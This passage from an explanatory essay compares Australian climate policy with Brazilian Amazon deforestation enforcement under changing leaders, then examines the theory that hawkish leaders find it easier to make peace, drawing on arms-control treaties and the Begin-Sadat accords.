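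Abbott won the election of September 2013 after promising to abolish the carbon price, and parliament repealed it in July 2014, once newly elected senators had taken their seats. In *Impact of the Carbon Price on Australia's Electricity Demand, Supply and Emissions* (2014), the economists O'Gorman and Jotzo estimated that the price had reduced power station emissions by 11 to 17 million tonnes over two years, less than 2 percent of Australia's total emissions. Two years was too short for companies to replace their power stations, and they had little reason to try when the likely next prime minister had promised to scrap the price.

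In 2015 Abbott set a target of cutting emissions to 26 to 28 percent below 2005 levels by 2030. Turnbull replaced him that September and ratified the Paris Agreement, but lost office in August 2018 after Liberals rebelled against his energy plan. It was the second time he had lost the party leadership in a fight over climate policy. Because these fights also brought down the leaders who set the policy, it is harder to tell how far changes of leader caused changes in policy.

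The next prime minister, Scott Morrison, had once waved a lump of coal in parliament. In October 2021, just before the UN climate conference in Glasgow, he adopted a goal of net zero emissions by 2050. The National Party, which represents many mining and farming districts, received an extra cabinet seat in return for agreeing to the goal. Morrison depended on the same coalition as before, so pressure from allies and business probably explains most of the change.

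Anthony Albanese won the 2022 election for Labor, and his Climate Change Act wrote the net zero goal into law along with a 43 percent cut by 2030. In September 2025 he added a target of 62 to 70 percent by 2035. The act also requires the independent Climate Change Authority to advise on progress every year. The Authority's *2026 Annual Progress Advice Consultation Paper* (2026) explains that the minister must respond to its recommendations in parliament. A government that misses a target therefore has to explain itself, but parliament can repeal the act.

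Sussan Ley, then the Coalition's leader, dropped its net zero commitment in November 2025. Under her successor, Angus Taylor, the Coalition published an energy plan that would repeal the Climate Change Act and remove the safeguard mechanism, which limits emissions from large industrial sites (MacroBusiness, *Coalition sound and fury about energy nothing*, 2026). Hannam (2026), in *Dumb and desperate*, notes that the Coalition introduced the mechanism and now promises to act within 30 days of winning power. Taylor was Morrison's minister for emissions reduction when Morrison adopted net zero. The changes may take longer than 30 days, since Abbott needed ten months and a new Senate to repeal the carbon price.

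### Emissions with and without land use

In the year to June 2026 Australia's emissions were 25.3 percent below their 2005 level, according to Xinhua's *Australia not on track to meet 2030 or 2035 emissions reduction targets* (2026). That looks like steady progress despite all the changes of government, but most of it came from the land. Without land use, emissions in the year to March 2026 were only about 4 percent lower than in 2005. Treacy (2026), in *Australia's Latest Emissions Report*, gives the official figures for each sector:

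| Sector | Change since 2005 |
|---|---|
| Electricity | −26.8% |
| Agriculture | −9.2% |
| Industrial processes | +4.5% |
| Leaks from mines, wells and pipelines | +6.9% |
| Fuel burned in industry and buildings | +19.9% |
| Transport | +23% |
| **All of these together** | **about −4%** |
| **Total including land use** | **about −25%** |

In 2005 Australia's land released about 77 million tonnes more greenhouse gas than it absorbed, mainly because farmers were clearing so much of it. It now absorbs 52 million tonnes more than it releases. This change of almost 129 million tonnes makes up more than four fifths of the national reduction in emissions. Treacy points out that international rules allow Australia to count this change, so the official total is correct, but many people would take that total to mean that the whole economy emits a quarter less.

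Queensland did much to reduce the clearing. In 2004 its Labor premier, Peter Beattie, passed a law to end most large-scale clearing of native forest by the end of 2006. This was one of the most effective climate measures in Australia's history, and a state government enacted it while Howard, the prime minister who did least about climate change, was still refusing to ratify Kyoto.

Australia's electricity emissions have fallen under both parties since about 2009. The Hazelwood coal station in Victoria, one of the most polluting, closed in 2017 under Turnbull because its owners decided that repairs would cost too much. Howard had introduced a modest renewable energy target in 2001, which Rudd enlarged and Abbott reduced but did not abolish. Xinhua reports that renewables grew from 24 percent of generating capacity in the main eastern grid in 2020, when Morrison was prime minister, to 44 percent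 in 2026. Cheaper solar panels would have helped renewables grow under any government.

A lack of policy affected transport. Australia had no efficiency standard for new cars until 2025, and the Coalition plans to abolish that standard too.

The Australian government expects emissions to be 42 percent below 2005 levels in 2030, just short of its target for that year, and 48 percent below in 2035, far short of its target for that year. Even the 2030 figure may be optimistic. The Point's *Government quietly releases forecasts showing Australia won't reach net zero until 2074* (2026) notes that the forecast includes an exceptionally large fall in 2030. The forecast also assumes that renewables will supply 82 percent of electricity by then. If they don't reach that share until 2032, emissions in 2030 would be only 38 percent below 2005 levels, according to Head Topics' *Australia's emissions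 fall 6.2 million tonnes*, a news aggregator's summary of the forecasts. Emissions fell by 6.2 million tonnes in the latest year, but the Climate Change Authority says they need to fall by 25 to 30 million tonnes every year.

The government also keeps revising its estimates of past emissions. A ministerial statement in pv magazine Australia's *Record renewable generation drives down Australia's emissions* put the reduction since 2005 at 27.4 percent in February 2026. By November the estimate was 25.3 percent, although emissions had kept falling. A revision can therefore change the estimated reduction by more than a year of real cuts, so we can conclude little from small differences between one prime minister and the next.

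### How Brazil polices the forest

Brazil gets most of its electricity from dams and other renewable sources, and forest clearing has usually been its largest source of emissions. Most of the cleared land in the Amazon becomes cattle pasture. Landowners there must normally keep 80 percent of their property as forest, and speculators clear public land hoping to claim it later. Most clearing is therefore illegal, and a president can reduce it by enforcing existing laws.

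Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva first became president in January 2003. The next year his government began a plan to reduce deforestation in the Amazon, known by its Portuguese initials, PPCDAm. His environment minister, Marina Silva, oversaw it. The plan and later additions to it worked in four main ways.

- **Satellite alerts.** Inspectors had often relied on tip-offs and arrived after the trees were down. In 2004 Brazil's space research institute, INPE, began sending them rapid alerts of new clearings from a system called DETER. A slower and more precise system, PRODES, provides the official figure for each year from August to July.
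- **Fines and embargoes.** Ibama, the federal environmental agency, fines people who clear illegally. Few of them pay, because appeals take years. But inspectors can also seize or destroy machinery and place an embargo on cleared land, so that nobody can legally farm it.
- **Credit rules.** Since 2008 farmers in the Amazon have had to show that they comply with environmental law, and document their claim to the land, before banks will give them farm loans. Many rely on subsidised loans, so losing access to credit can hurt more than an unpaid fine.
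- **Protected areas.** Speculators have little hope of obtaining legal title to land inside a reserve or an indigenous territory, so they have less reason to clear it. The government created many of these areas in the path of the clearing.

Lula didn't need a new vote in Congress for most of this. Presidents can create reserves by decree, and they choose the head of Ibama. Under the constitution, only a law passed by Congress can reduce a reserve, but the next president can stop the inspections.

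### Clearing under four presidents

PRODES shows how much forest the Amazon lost at each turning point:

| Year to July | Area cleared (km²) | President |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 27,772 | Lula |
| 2012 | 4,571 | Dilma Rousseff |
| 2016 | 7,893 | Rousseff until May, then Michel Temer |
| 2018 | 7,536 | Temer |
| 2021 | 13,038 | Jair Bolsonaro |
| 2022 | 11,594 | Bolsonaro |
| 2023 | 9,064 | Bolsonaro until December, then Lula |
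| 2026 | 3,335 (estimate) | Lula |

Clearing peaked in 2004, Lula's second year in office, so his election alone did not reduce it. It fell only after his government began the action plan, and it kept falling after Silva resigned in 2008 and after Rousseff, from the same party, succeeded Lula in 2011.

Deforestation began rising well before Bolsonaro. It increased by 65 percent between 2012 and 2018, and more forest was cleared in the year to July 2016, almost entirely under Rousseff, than in either of the two full years under Temer. In 2012 Rousseff had signed a new forest law that excused many landowners from penalties for clearing illegally before July 2008. She vetoed parts of it, but the farming bloc in Congress was too strong to ignore. A deep recession then reduced the money for enforcement. Temer needed the same bloc in 2017 to stop Congress from sending him to trial for corruption,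 and he made it easier for people who had occupied public land to gain title to it.

Bolsonaro, who took office in January 2019, had campaigned against Ibama's fines. A decree that April gave offenders a conciliation hearing before their cases could proceed, but officials held very few. In August he dismissed the head of INPE, whose alerts showed that clearing was increasing. Veja's *Desmatamento cai ao menor nível desde 1988 na Amazônia e no Cerrado* reports that his government discontinued the action plan in 2020. According to TGCOM24's *Brasile, deforestazione in Amazzonia al minimo storico dal 1988*, the Amazon lost more than 45,000 square kilometres of forest in his four years, about 60 percent more than in the previous four.

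Lula returned to office on 1 January 2023, in the middle of a PRODES year. Compared with the same months a year earlier, the area under DETER alerts was 54 percent larger in the last five months of 2022 and 42 percent smaller in the first seven months of 2023. Lula restored the action plan, and Ibama went back to imposing fines and embargoes.

Superinteressante's *Desmatamento na Amazônia e no Cerrado cai para o menor nível* reports that clearing fell by another 41.8 percent in the year to July 2026, to the lowest level since monitoring began in 1988. INPE has not yet published the final figure. Brandão (2026), in *Desmatamento na Amazônia cai 36,87% no último ano*, reports that the separate alert system recorded 2,874 square kilometres under alert, also a record low. The Observatório do Clima, a network of Brazilian environmental groups that campaigns for these policies, calculates that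 the fall in alerts since 2023 has prevented 2.2 billion tonnes of emissions, nearly five times what Australia emits in a year.

### The Amazon Fund

In 2008 Brazil set up the Amazon Fund. Other countries donate to it in return for reductions in forest clearing that have already happened. Norway gave most of the money and Germany most of the rest. Donors could check INPE's figures before paying, so they did not have to trust a Brazilian president's promises.

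Bolsonaro's government dissolved the Amazon Fund's committees in 2019. Norway and Germany suspended their donations, and around 3 billion reais (more than 500 million dollars) sat unused. Bolsonaro still did not restore the committees, perhaps because his supporters in farming and mining gained little from the money.

Lula reopened the Amazon Fund on his first day back in office, but the Supreme Court had ordered the government to do so two months earlier. Bolsonaro would therefore have had to reopen it if he had won, though he would have had little reason to expect much money from Norway while deforestation was so high.

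### Policy or prices?

Farmers clear more land when soy and beef sell for more. Prices fell after 2004, just as Lula's plan began, so lower prices alone might have slowed deforestation. Assunção, Gandour and Rocha tested this in *Deforestation Slowdown in the Brazilian Amazon: Prices or Policies?* (2015), using data on Amazon municipalities from 2002 to 2009. They estimated how clearing responded to farm prices, then looked for any further fall after the new policies of 2004 and 2008, which should have had most effect where farmers had the least land they could legally clear. They found that prices mattered, but that the policies prevented about 73,000 square kilometres of clearing between 2005 and 2009, or 56 percent of what would otherwise have happened.

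This estimate may credit the government with some things it did not do. In 2006, for example, after a campaign by Greenpeace, the big soy traders promised to stop buying soy grown on newly cleared land in the Amazon.

The same economists later used cloud cover to isolate the effect of enforcement, in *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (2023). DETER cannot detect clearing through clouds, so inspectors receive fewer alerts from cloudy places. Because farmers do not control the clouds, the study could treat cloud cover as something close to an experiment after accounting for rainfall and temperature. Ibama issued fewer fines where clouds hid the ground, and more clearing followed.

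*The Brazilian Amazon's Double Reversal of Fortune* (Burgess, Costa and Olken, 2019) compares forest just inside Brazil's border with forest just across it. Land, climate and world prices for beef and soy are much the same on both sides, but Brazil's laws stop at the border. Between 2001 and 2005 the Brazilian side lost forest at more than three times the rate of the other side. The difference disappeared in 2006 and returned in 2014, when Brazil was relaxing its rules and sliding into recession. The study supports the claims that policy mattered and that the trouble began under Rousseff. However, most clearing takes place far from the border, and the neighbouring countries may have changed their own policies.

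These studies mostly concern earlier years, and they can't show how much of the fall since 2022 was due to Lula. Soy has also become cheaper since then. Veja notes that the result depends on state and local governments and economic conditions as well as federal enforcement. But clearing began to fall in January 2023, the month Lula took office, and prices are unlikely to explain that timing.

### The elections of 2022 and 2026

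Lula beat Bolsonaro in October 2022 by 50.9 percent to 49.1. Few Brazilians voted mainly on the Amazon, so public demand for protecting it does little to explain Lula's win. Bolsonaro would have won if about one voter in a hundred had switched to him, and nothing he had done suggests that he would have restored the action plan.

The 2026 election was almost as close. Bolsonaro was serving a 27-year sentence for plotting a coup after his defeat, and his son Flávio, a senator, ran instead. El Comercio's *¿Quién ganó las elecciones en Brasil 2026?* (2026) reports that Flávio Bolsonaro won 47.03 percent in the first round on 4 October and Lula 45.16. INPE published its record low on 16 October, between the two rounds. Santos's *Lula Leads Split Brazil, 99.9% Counted* (2026) reports that Lula won the second round on 25 October by 51.78 percent to 48.22, with almost every vote counted. KJZZ's *Brazil's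 left-wing President Lula elected for fourth term* (2026) notes that he was the first candidate since Brazil returned to democracy to win after trailing in the first round.

Flávio Bolsonaro refused to concede and asked for the result to be annulled, according to PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026). The forest was again a minor issue in the campaign, so the policy that has protected it could have ended for reasons largely unrelated to the forest.

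### Why forests respond faster than power stations

Suppose Arvia has 40 coal power stations that each last 40 years, so one wears out every year. A new prime minister who replaces each worn-out station with wind and solar power will cut coal emissions by only 2.5 percent of the original total a year, or 7.5 percent in a three-year term. The next prime minister can stop building wind farms but is unlikely to demolish the existing ones. Suppose also that ranchers in Belmark clear 10,000 square kilometres of forest a year. If a new president's inspectors stop half of this clearing, emissions from it fall by half within a year. But if the next president withdraws the inspectors, clearing can return to 10,000 square kilometres a year later.

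Brazil's president also has more direct control over Ibama than an Australian prime minister has over power companies. Rudd and Abbott both had to wait for the Senate. The Australian states decide much of what gets built, and Albanese's government now complains that Queensland has dropped its renewable energy targets and is keeping its coal plants open longer. An opposition promise to scrap climate policy can also discourage investors even while Labor is in office, if a wind farm needs twenty years to repay them.

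The difference depends more on the source of the emissions than on the country. Queensland's clearing law reduced Australia's emissions faster than any federal energy policy. Brazil's other large area of clearing, the Cerrado savanna, also supports this, because landowners there may legally clear most of their property and state governments issue many of the permits. Before 2026, clearing in the Cerrado was lowest in 2019, Bolsonaro's first year. In 2023 it rose slightly while falling in the Amazon. It has since dropped to a new low of 5,516 square kilometres, so Lula's government may have found ways to reduce legal clearing too, though this took longer than in the Amazon.

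Slow change gives Australia some protection against a future Coalition government, because the solar panels already on roofs will keep working whoever wins. Brazil has less protection because presidents can quickly stop forest clearing or let it resume, and cleared forest takes decades to grow back.

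## Whether hawkish leaders find it easier to make peace

Lula and Bolsonaro governed roughly as their voters expected, but Richard Nixon surprised his when he visited Beijing in 1972 after two decades of attacking its government. People have said ever since that only Nixon could go to China. The idea is that a leader known for toughness can make peace with an enemy more easily than one known for wanting peace, because fewer people at home will suspect a sell-out. If so, a new hawkish leader might open the way to an agreement as readily as a dovish one.

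### What voters can learn from a proposal

The economists Cukierman and Tommasi (1998) gave the saying a formal basis in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* Leaders can use specialists and secret intelligence to judge whether a policy is likely to work. Most voters can't, so they have to judge a proposal partly by who is making it.

Suppose voters in Arvia think Belmark is as likely to keep a treaty as to cheat on it, while Arvia's leader knows which it will do. In 200 such situations, Belmark would keep the treaty in 100 and cheat in the other 100. A dove likes treaties so much that he proposes one in all 100 situations where Belmark would keep it and in 80 where Belmark would cheat. A hawk dislikes treaties, so he proposes one in only 50 of the situations where Belmark would keep it and in 5 where Belmark would cheat.

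| | Dove | Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties proposed when Belmark would keep them | 100 | 50 |
| Treaties proposed when Belmark would cheat | 80 | 5 |
| Chance that a proposed treaty is sound | 100 in 180, or 56% | 50 in 55, or 91% |

The dove's proposal raises voters' confidence that conditions are good only slightly, from 50 percent to about 56 percent, while the hawk's raises it to about 91 percent. Under Bayes' rule, the rule for how far new evidence should change a belief, voters multiply their starting odds by how much more often this leader proposes treaties in good conditions than in bad ones. For the dove that is 100 divided by 80, or 1.25, and for the hawk it is 50 divided by 5, or 10. If voters want to be 75 percent sure before they support a treaty, they will accept the hawk's and reject the dove's, even if the two texts are identical.

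The hawk keeps this advantage only while voters believe he would seldom propose a bad treaty. If they suspect he wants a Nobel Prize or a distraction from a scandal, and so would propose a treaty in 40 of the bad situations, their confidence in his proposal falls to 50 in 90, or 56 percent, the same as for the dove.

In an earlier version of their paper, Cukierman and Tommasi (1995) expect such reversals when the policy change is large and rare, the leader needs majority support, and voters must decide before they can see the results. One of their economic examples is Carlos Menem, a president from Argentina's populist Peronist party who brought in free-market reforms. They admit that Margaret Thatcher's reforms in Britain were what people expected of her. In their model, moderate right-wing policies still come mostly from the right, and only extreme ones are more likely to come from the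 left, so a small arms agreement may not need a hawkish leader.

In *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, Cowen and Sutter (1998) distinguish between disputes over information, where everyone might agree if they knew the facts, and disputes over values, which no facts would settle. Politicians know which kind they are dealing with, but voters do not. A hawk's proposal can reassure people who worry that China will break its promises, but not those who think it wrong to deal with a communist government on any terms.

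### Why hawks may still decline

Whether hawks make better peacemakers depends on how sure voters want to be that a treaty is sound. The hawk in the example passes up half of the good opportunities, but if voters insist on being 75 percent sure, he still gets 50 sound treaties while the dove gets none. If voters accept anything over 50 percent, the dove gets 100 sound treaties, along with 80 that Belmark will break.

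The political scientist Kenneth Schultz argued in 2005 that peace made by hawks may last longer, but that hawks may still decline to make it. A dove's agreement is at risk if a hawk wins the next election, as Obama's agreement with Iran was. A hawk's main opponents usually want peace at least as much as he does, so they have less reason to undo his work. According to Goldfien's account of Schultz's view, making peace can also help a hawk politically by moving him towards the centre, where he may win over the median voter. But a hawk may still decline, because hawks tend to expect less from cooperation and because settling a quarrel gives up an issue on which voters may have trusted his party more than its rivals.

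The American record on how long such agreements last is mixed. Republican presidents signed the ABM and INF treaties, which each lasted about thirty years, longer than New START. But later Republican presidents withdrew from both.

### An experiment on American voters

History is a poor test of the theory. A dove who expects political trouble at home may make an offer only when it is very likely to succeed, which would make doves look more successful than if they tried as often as hawks. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to hear about a hawk or a dove. The political scientists Mattes and Weeks ran a series of such experiments for *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019).

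In April and May 2017 they surveyed a representative sample of 1,200 Americans about an imaginary President Richards in the year 2027. Some respondents read that he was known as a hawk and others that he was known as a dove, and his party also varied at random. All of them read that relations with China were very tense and that the Arctic was a flashpoint. Half then read that Richards had withdrawn troops and cancelled military exercises there, and the other half read that he had changed nothing. All the respondents then said whether they approved of how he was doing his job.

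Mattes and Weeks (2018) report that the peaceful gesture raised disapproval of the dove by 35 percentage points and of the hawk by 12, a difference of 23 points. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If it had taken advantage of the United States, they punished both presidents, the dove more heavily. If it had responded in a friendly way, the hawk was more popular than if he had done nothing, but the dove was still less popular.

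That last result is hard to explain by information alone. Once voters know that China has responded well, they no longer need the president's reputation to guess whether it will, so success should have closed most of the gap. Mattes and Weeks found that respondents did have more confidence in a hawk's peace policy, but also that they saw a hawk who made peace as a moderate. Making peace may only confirm what people disliked about a dove.

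Mattes and Weeks published these figures in May 2018, a month before Donald Trump met the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, in Singapore, and suggested that Trump could sell a deal to Americans more easily than Barack Obama or Bernie Sanders could have. Schultz and two colleagues argued at the time that Trump could not count on a hawk's advantage. Trump met Kim three times in 2018 and 2019, but North Korea accepted no binding limits on its nuclear weapons. The two governments disagreed about what each would give up, and Trump's reputation at home could not resolve that disagreement.

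### How the other side sees a hawk

A hawkish reputation that reassures voters at home may make a rival distrustful. In 2021 the two researchers tested this by asking Americans how to respond to a peaceful gesture from an imaginary Russian president, again in the Arctic in 2027. The president was either a hawk or a dove, and he closed either one Russian base or most of them. Respondents then said whether the United States should build more bases, keep the same number or close some.

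In one study, with 2,186 respondents, the United States began with nine bases to Russia's seven. When a hawkish Russian leader closed one base, about 30 percent of respondents wanted to close American bases in return. When a dove did the same, support was 16 percentage points higher. In the other study, with 2,389 respondents, Russia began with nine bases to America's seven. About 17 percent wanted to reciprocate when a hawk closed one base. Support was less than 3 percentage points higher for a dove, which was not a statistically significant difference.

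In the second study, the size of the concession mattered far more than who made it. Respondents in both studies were 31 points more likely to believe that a dovish leader wanted peace than that a hawkish one did. But when Russia would still have had more bases than the United States, most people saw no reason for the United States to close any, whatever they thought of Russia's president. When Russia instead closed seven of its nine bases, support for reciprocating rose from 18 to 44 percent, averaged across hawkish and dovish presidents, and the dove's advantage became significant, at 6 points.

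Even a large concession didn't close the gap between a hawk and a dove, although the researchers had expected it to do so by proving the hawk's sincerity. Where the United States started out stronger, the dove still had a 12-point advantage after Russia closed five of its seven bases.

A hawk can therefore have an advantage at home and a disadvantage abroad. The figures for the two effects can't be compared directly, because one measures disapproval of a president and the other measures support for closing bases. But they suggest that a country may do better with a hawk if its main obstacle is domestic opposition, and with a dove if it is a suspicious rival.

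### What imaginary presidents leave out

The respondents did not hear opposition leaders or television presenters accuse the president of giving the country away. The researchers told them he was a hawk, but real reputations can be disputed. By 1987, for example, some conservatives no longer trusted Ronald Reagan to stand up to Moscow. Americans in 2017 or 2021 may also have reacted differently from Israelis in 1977 or Americans in 1972.

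Real voters are also much less attentive than people taking a survey about the Arctic. In December 2010, shortly before the Senate voted on New START, 52 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they had heard only a little about the treaty, and 31 percent said they had heard nothing. The opinions of voters who know so little about a treaty can't constrain a president very much. Officials and legislators know more, but they may not react differently. When the researchers looked at the respondents who most resembled political elites in education, income, age and political interest, they found much the same results. This offers some reassurance that the findings apply to elites, but those respondents, unlike senators, don't have to run for office.

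### The price a dove pays

Senators follow arms treaties more closely than voters do, and the president can bargain with them. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) argue in *The Ratification Premium* that doves can also get treaties approved, but have to give senators more in return, and they call these extra concessions the ratification premium. They write that Hubert Humphrey could have gone to China if he had won in 1968, but "his ticket would have been more expensive" than Nixon's.

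In the model, a country spends a share m of its resources on its military and its rival spends a share f. A politician values the outcome at (1 − m) + g × m/(m + f). The first part is what remains for other uses, and the second is the benefit of being strong relative to the rival. A hawk cares more about strength than a dove does, so he has a higher g.

Suppose that Arvia spends 30 percent of its resources on its military and Belmark spends 10 percent. By this formula, a hawk with a g of 1.6 is content with 30 percent, but a dove with a g of 0.9 would rather spend 20 percent, even without a treaty. Now suppose a treaty would reduce Arvia's share to 20 percent and Belmark's to 2.5 percent. The hawk will sign only if Belmark will actually make its cut. The dove would sign even if he knew that Belmark would cheat, because he wanted to cut spending anyway, so senators can't infer anything about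 Belmark from his signature.

A dovish president can respond by persuading a senator who is an expert on defence, preferably a hawkish one, to endorse the treaty. Such a senator can see the same evidence as the president and will want something in return. Kreps and colleagues show in a formal appendix that an endorsement the president has bought can still be informative to other senators if everyone knows the price. Suppose the expert would endorse a sound treaty in return for 10 billion dollars' worth of new weapons, but would want 50 billion to endorse an unsound one. The other senators can then conclude that the treaty is sound if the expert accepts 10 billion, and should vote against it if the president has to pay 50 billion.

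The concession a president makes to win a senator's endorsement is usually support for weapons that the treaty doesn't cover. A senator who endorsed a nuclear treaty in return for a new motorway would lose the credibility that made the endorsement valuable. A dove's treaty may therefore reduce a country's total military effort by much less than one would expect from its headline figures. More dovish presidents want deeper cuts and have to concede more to get them.

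### SALT I and SALT II

Nixon had to concede very little to hawks at home for the agreements of 1972. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a new missile submarine, the Trident, and a new bomber, the B-1, and Nixon agreed to both. Kissinger later said these were steps the administration was "determined to do anyway." Senator Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, complained that SALT I allowed the Soviet Union more missiles, but he settled for an amendment, which Nixon supported, calling for equal numbers in the next treaty. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, said of the Republican right that "they have nowhere else to go."

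In his inaugural address in January 1977, Jimmy Carter said his ultimate goal was to eliminate all nuclear weapons. He then cancelled the B-1 bomber and cut planned defence spending. When he signed SALT II in June 1979, the treaty's critics could say he had already been disarming without getting anything from Moscow in return. Seven months earlier, Madeleine Albright, who handled relations with Congress for the National Security Council, had calculated that Carter needed to win over 20 of the 24 undecided senators.

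Carter sought endorsements for SALT II from several people. To please Jackson, he had accepted the senator's protégé, General Edward Rowny, as the Joint Chiefs' representative at the talks. But Rowny resigned just before the signing, and Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, had helped Carter pass an unpopular treaty on the Panama Canal. But Baker wanted to be president himself, and he came out against SALT II on 27 June.

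In the summer of 1979 Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom other senators trusted on military matters, offered to support the treaty if Carter increased defence spending by at least 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. Carter had requested 3 percent. He publicly refused Nunn's offer in July. Three liberal senators had already warned him against winning ratification by agreeing to weapons that the treaty didn't limit. But Carter gave way in stages, and on 12 December he announced an increase of about 4 percent.

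By then the dispute over the Soviet brigade in Cuba had delayed the hearings, and in November Iranian militants took the American embassy staff in Tehran hostage. The Foreign Relations Committee still approved SALT II that month by 9 votes to 6. On 17 December Nunn and 18 other senators wrote to Carter that he had not yet done enough. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan later that month ended the treaty's chances in the Senate. Dan Caldwell, who wrote a book on the episode, believes that the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted in mid to late August.

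Kreps and colleagues conclude that Carter could have made the extra concessions needed to get SALT II ratified, until events in 1979 made that impossible. The evidence for this is good, since senators were openly bargaining over what they wanted in return for their votes. But it is less clear that a hawk would have done better. Carter's Republican predecessor, Gerald Ford, never finished the treaty. Being a Republican did little to protect Ford when Ronald Reagan ran against him for the party's nomination in 1976 and attacked détente from the right. Hardly any president could have asked the Senate to approve a Soviet treaty in the weeks after the invasion of Afghanistan. Reagan campaigned against SALT II in 1980, but as president he kept to its main limits until 1986. Many conservatives who had fought the treaty tolerated this, perhaps because they trusted Reagan.

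### The Moscow Treaty and New START

George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty of 2002 and Obama's New START of 2010 make a better comparison because they set fairly similar limits on long-range warheads. Bush's negotiators needed only five months. John Kerry, then a Democratic senator, said the Moscow Treaty was as "flimsy" as any treaty the Senate had considered, because it had no inspections of its own. The Senate voted 50 to 45 against amendments to strengthen its verification, then approved the treaty unanimously in March 2003. Twenty-six senators voted against New START, even though it included inspections.

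| Agreement | President | Senate vote | Main side payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty and SALT I | Nixon | 88–2 on each | A submarine and a bomber that he already wanted |
| SALT II | Carter | None | Defence spending to rise by about 4% a year, not 3% |
| Moscow Treaty | Bush | 95–0 | Almost none |
| New START | Obama | 71–26 | About $85 billion over ten years for laboratories and factories |

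Michael McFaul, who advised Obama on Russia, told Kreps and colleagues that Bush could have asked senators to trust him, but many did not trust Obama to have made the best deal he could. Senator Jeff Sessions of Alabama gave almost exactly the model's reasoning when he said that people who wanted a world with no nuclear weapons could not be effective negotiators in tense situations.

Between the two votes, however, Russia invaded Georgia in 2008 and the parties in Congress moved further apart. Republican senators in 2010 could also gain by denying Obama a success, whatever they thought of the treaty. The model can't separate partisan motives from hawkish ones, because in it a senator who dislikes the president's party behaves just like a more hawkish senator.

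A longer list of treaties shows the same pattern. Kreps and colleagues count fifteen major arms agreements between Washington and Moscow since 1945. Republican presidents signed nine, and the Senate approved all nine, never with more than six votes against. Democrats signed six. The Senate rejected one, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, and never voted on SALT II. Of the other four, only the Outer Space Treaty had fewer than fifteen senators against it. With so few treaties, the difference in approval rates is not statistically significant, but the treaties Democrats signed clearly met more opposition.

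Party voting patterns offer a simpler explanation than what senators learn from a president's reputation. Nearly all Democratic senators vote for arms treaties whoever signed them, while many Republicans vote against those signed by Democrats. A Republican president can therefore rely on Democratic votes and needs only some Republican ones. This would give hawks an advantage even if every senator already knew what Russia would do.

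### Hawks in democracies, doves in autocracies

Mikhail Gorbachev was a dove, and he did more than Reagan to bring about the INF Treaty. Goldfien explains this by whether leaders have to win elections. A hawk's reputation helps by reassuring voters, so it should matter much less where voters can't remove the leader. In the example of Arvia and Belmark, a dove who needs no one's approval gets all 100 sound treaties, while the hawk gets 50. On this reasoning, hawks are better peacemakers in democracies and doves are better in autocracies.

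Autocrats also depend on people who can remove them. But Goldfien argues that these people, such as generals and party officials, usually know a good deal about foreign affairs, and that autocrats often rely on them for information. They don't need to guess from a leader's reputation whether a rival can be trusted, so a hawk has no special advantage in convincing them. This may be too generous to such officials, because a reputation for softness can be dangerous in an autocracy even if everyone is well informed. Beria's colleagues in 1953 knew as much about East Germany as he did, and they still used his supposed softness on it against him.

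The theory also predicts that democratic hawks and autocratic doves will seek each other out as negotiating partners, as Reagan and Gorbachev did.

### Begin and Sadat

Goldfien tests the theory on Reagan and Gorbachev and on the peace between Israel and Egypt. Menachem Begin became Israel's prime minister in 1977. He had led the Irgun, an underground armed group that fought British rule in Palestine, and *Time* magazine called him a "superhawk". Sadat, Egypt's president since 1970, had never faced a competitive election. Goldfien classes him as a dove. At Nasser's funeral, Sadat told an American envoy that all he wanted was peace.

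In September 1977 Sadat sent a deputy prime minister to Morocco to meet Israel's foreign minister, Moshe Dayan, in secret. Two months later he flew to Jerusalem and spoke to the Israeli parliament, which no Arab leader had done before. Police broke up student protests in Egypt, and Sadat continued the negotiations after his foreign ministers resigned over them. At Camp David in September 1978, with Carter mediating, he and Begin agreed that Israel would return the Sinai peninsula, which it had captured in 1967, and that Egypt would make peace.

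Begin had to convince the Israeli public, and his reputation helped. The Israeli scholar Yaacov Bar-Siman-Tov, whom Goldfien cites, writes that people reasoned that if even Begin had accepted such concessions, there must be no other choice. The voters of Arvia reason the same way when a hawk proposes a treaty. Just before parliament voted on the accords, 75 percent of Israelis supported them.

Sadat seems to have seen the advantage of dealing with such a man. In 1975, when Yitzhak Rabin led Israel, Sadat complained to the American ambassador that the country lacked a leader who could guide the public. According to Kissinger, Sadat thought a strong Israeli leader would make peace and an affable one would not. The Israelis valued Sadat's eagerness and his willingness to make a separate peace that left the Palestinians' future vague.

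Begin may have been acting less against type than he seemed. He gave up the Sinai but kept the West Bank, which mattered far more to him. The Camp David accords also passed easily in parliament because the Labour opposition mostly supported them, while many in Begin's coalition did not. If a Labour prime minister had offered to return the Sinai, Begin would have been leading the opposition. As in the US Senate, the hawk may have had an advantage partly because his opponents were doves.

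Scholars also disagree about whether Sadat was a dove. In their 1995 version, Cukierman and Tommasi list him as a hawk, with Begin and Nixon, because he had launched the 1973 war. The abstract of another version gives only Begin and Nixon as examples. Goldfien classifies Sadat as a dove based on what he said when he took office, and treats the war as an exception in years of overtures to Israel. Both readings are plausible, but a theory about hawks and doves is hard to test if careful scholars can classify one of its main examples as either.

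Sadat was also less free from his public than the theory assumes. In January 1977, ten months before he flew to Jerusalem, riots over the price of bread forced him to restore food subsidies. In October 1981, Egyptian soldiers from an Islamist group shot him dead at a military parade, partly because of the peace with Israel. The treaty survived under his successor, Hosni Mubarak.

### Nixon, Mao and the missing failures

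Nixon's opening to China fits half of Goldfien's theory. Nixon was an elected hawk, and Mao Zedong told him, "I like rightists," or words close to that. Goldfien uses the remark as evidence that foreign leaders prefer to deal with democratic hawks, but he doesn't examine the case further. Mao is difficult to fit into the theory because, by Goldfien's standard, he was an autocratic hawk, the kind of autocrat who should be least likely to make peace. He had sent Chinese troops to fight the Americans in Korea, and later broke with Moscow partly because he thought Khrushchev too keen on peaceful coexistence with the West.

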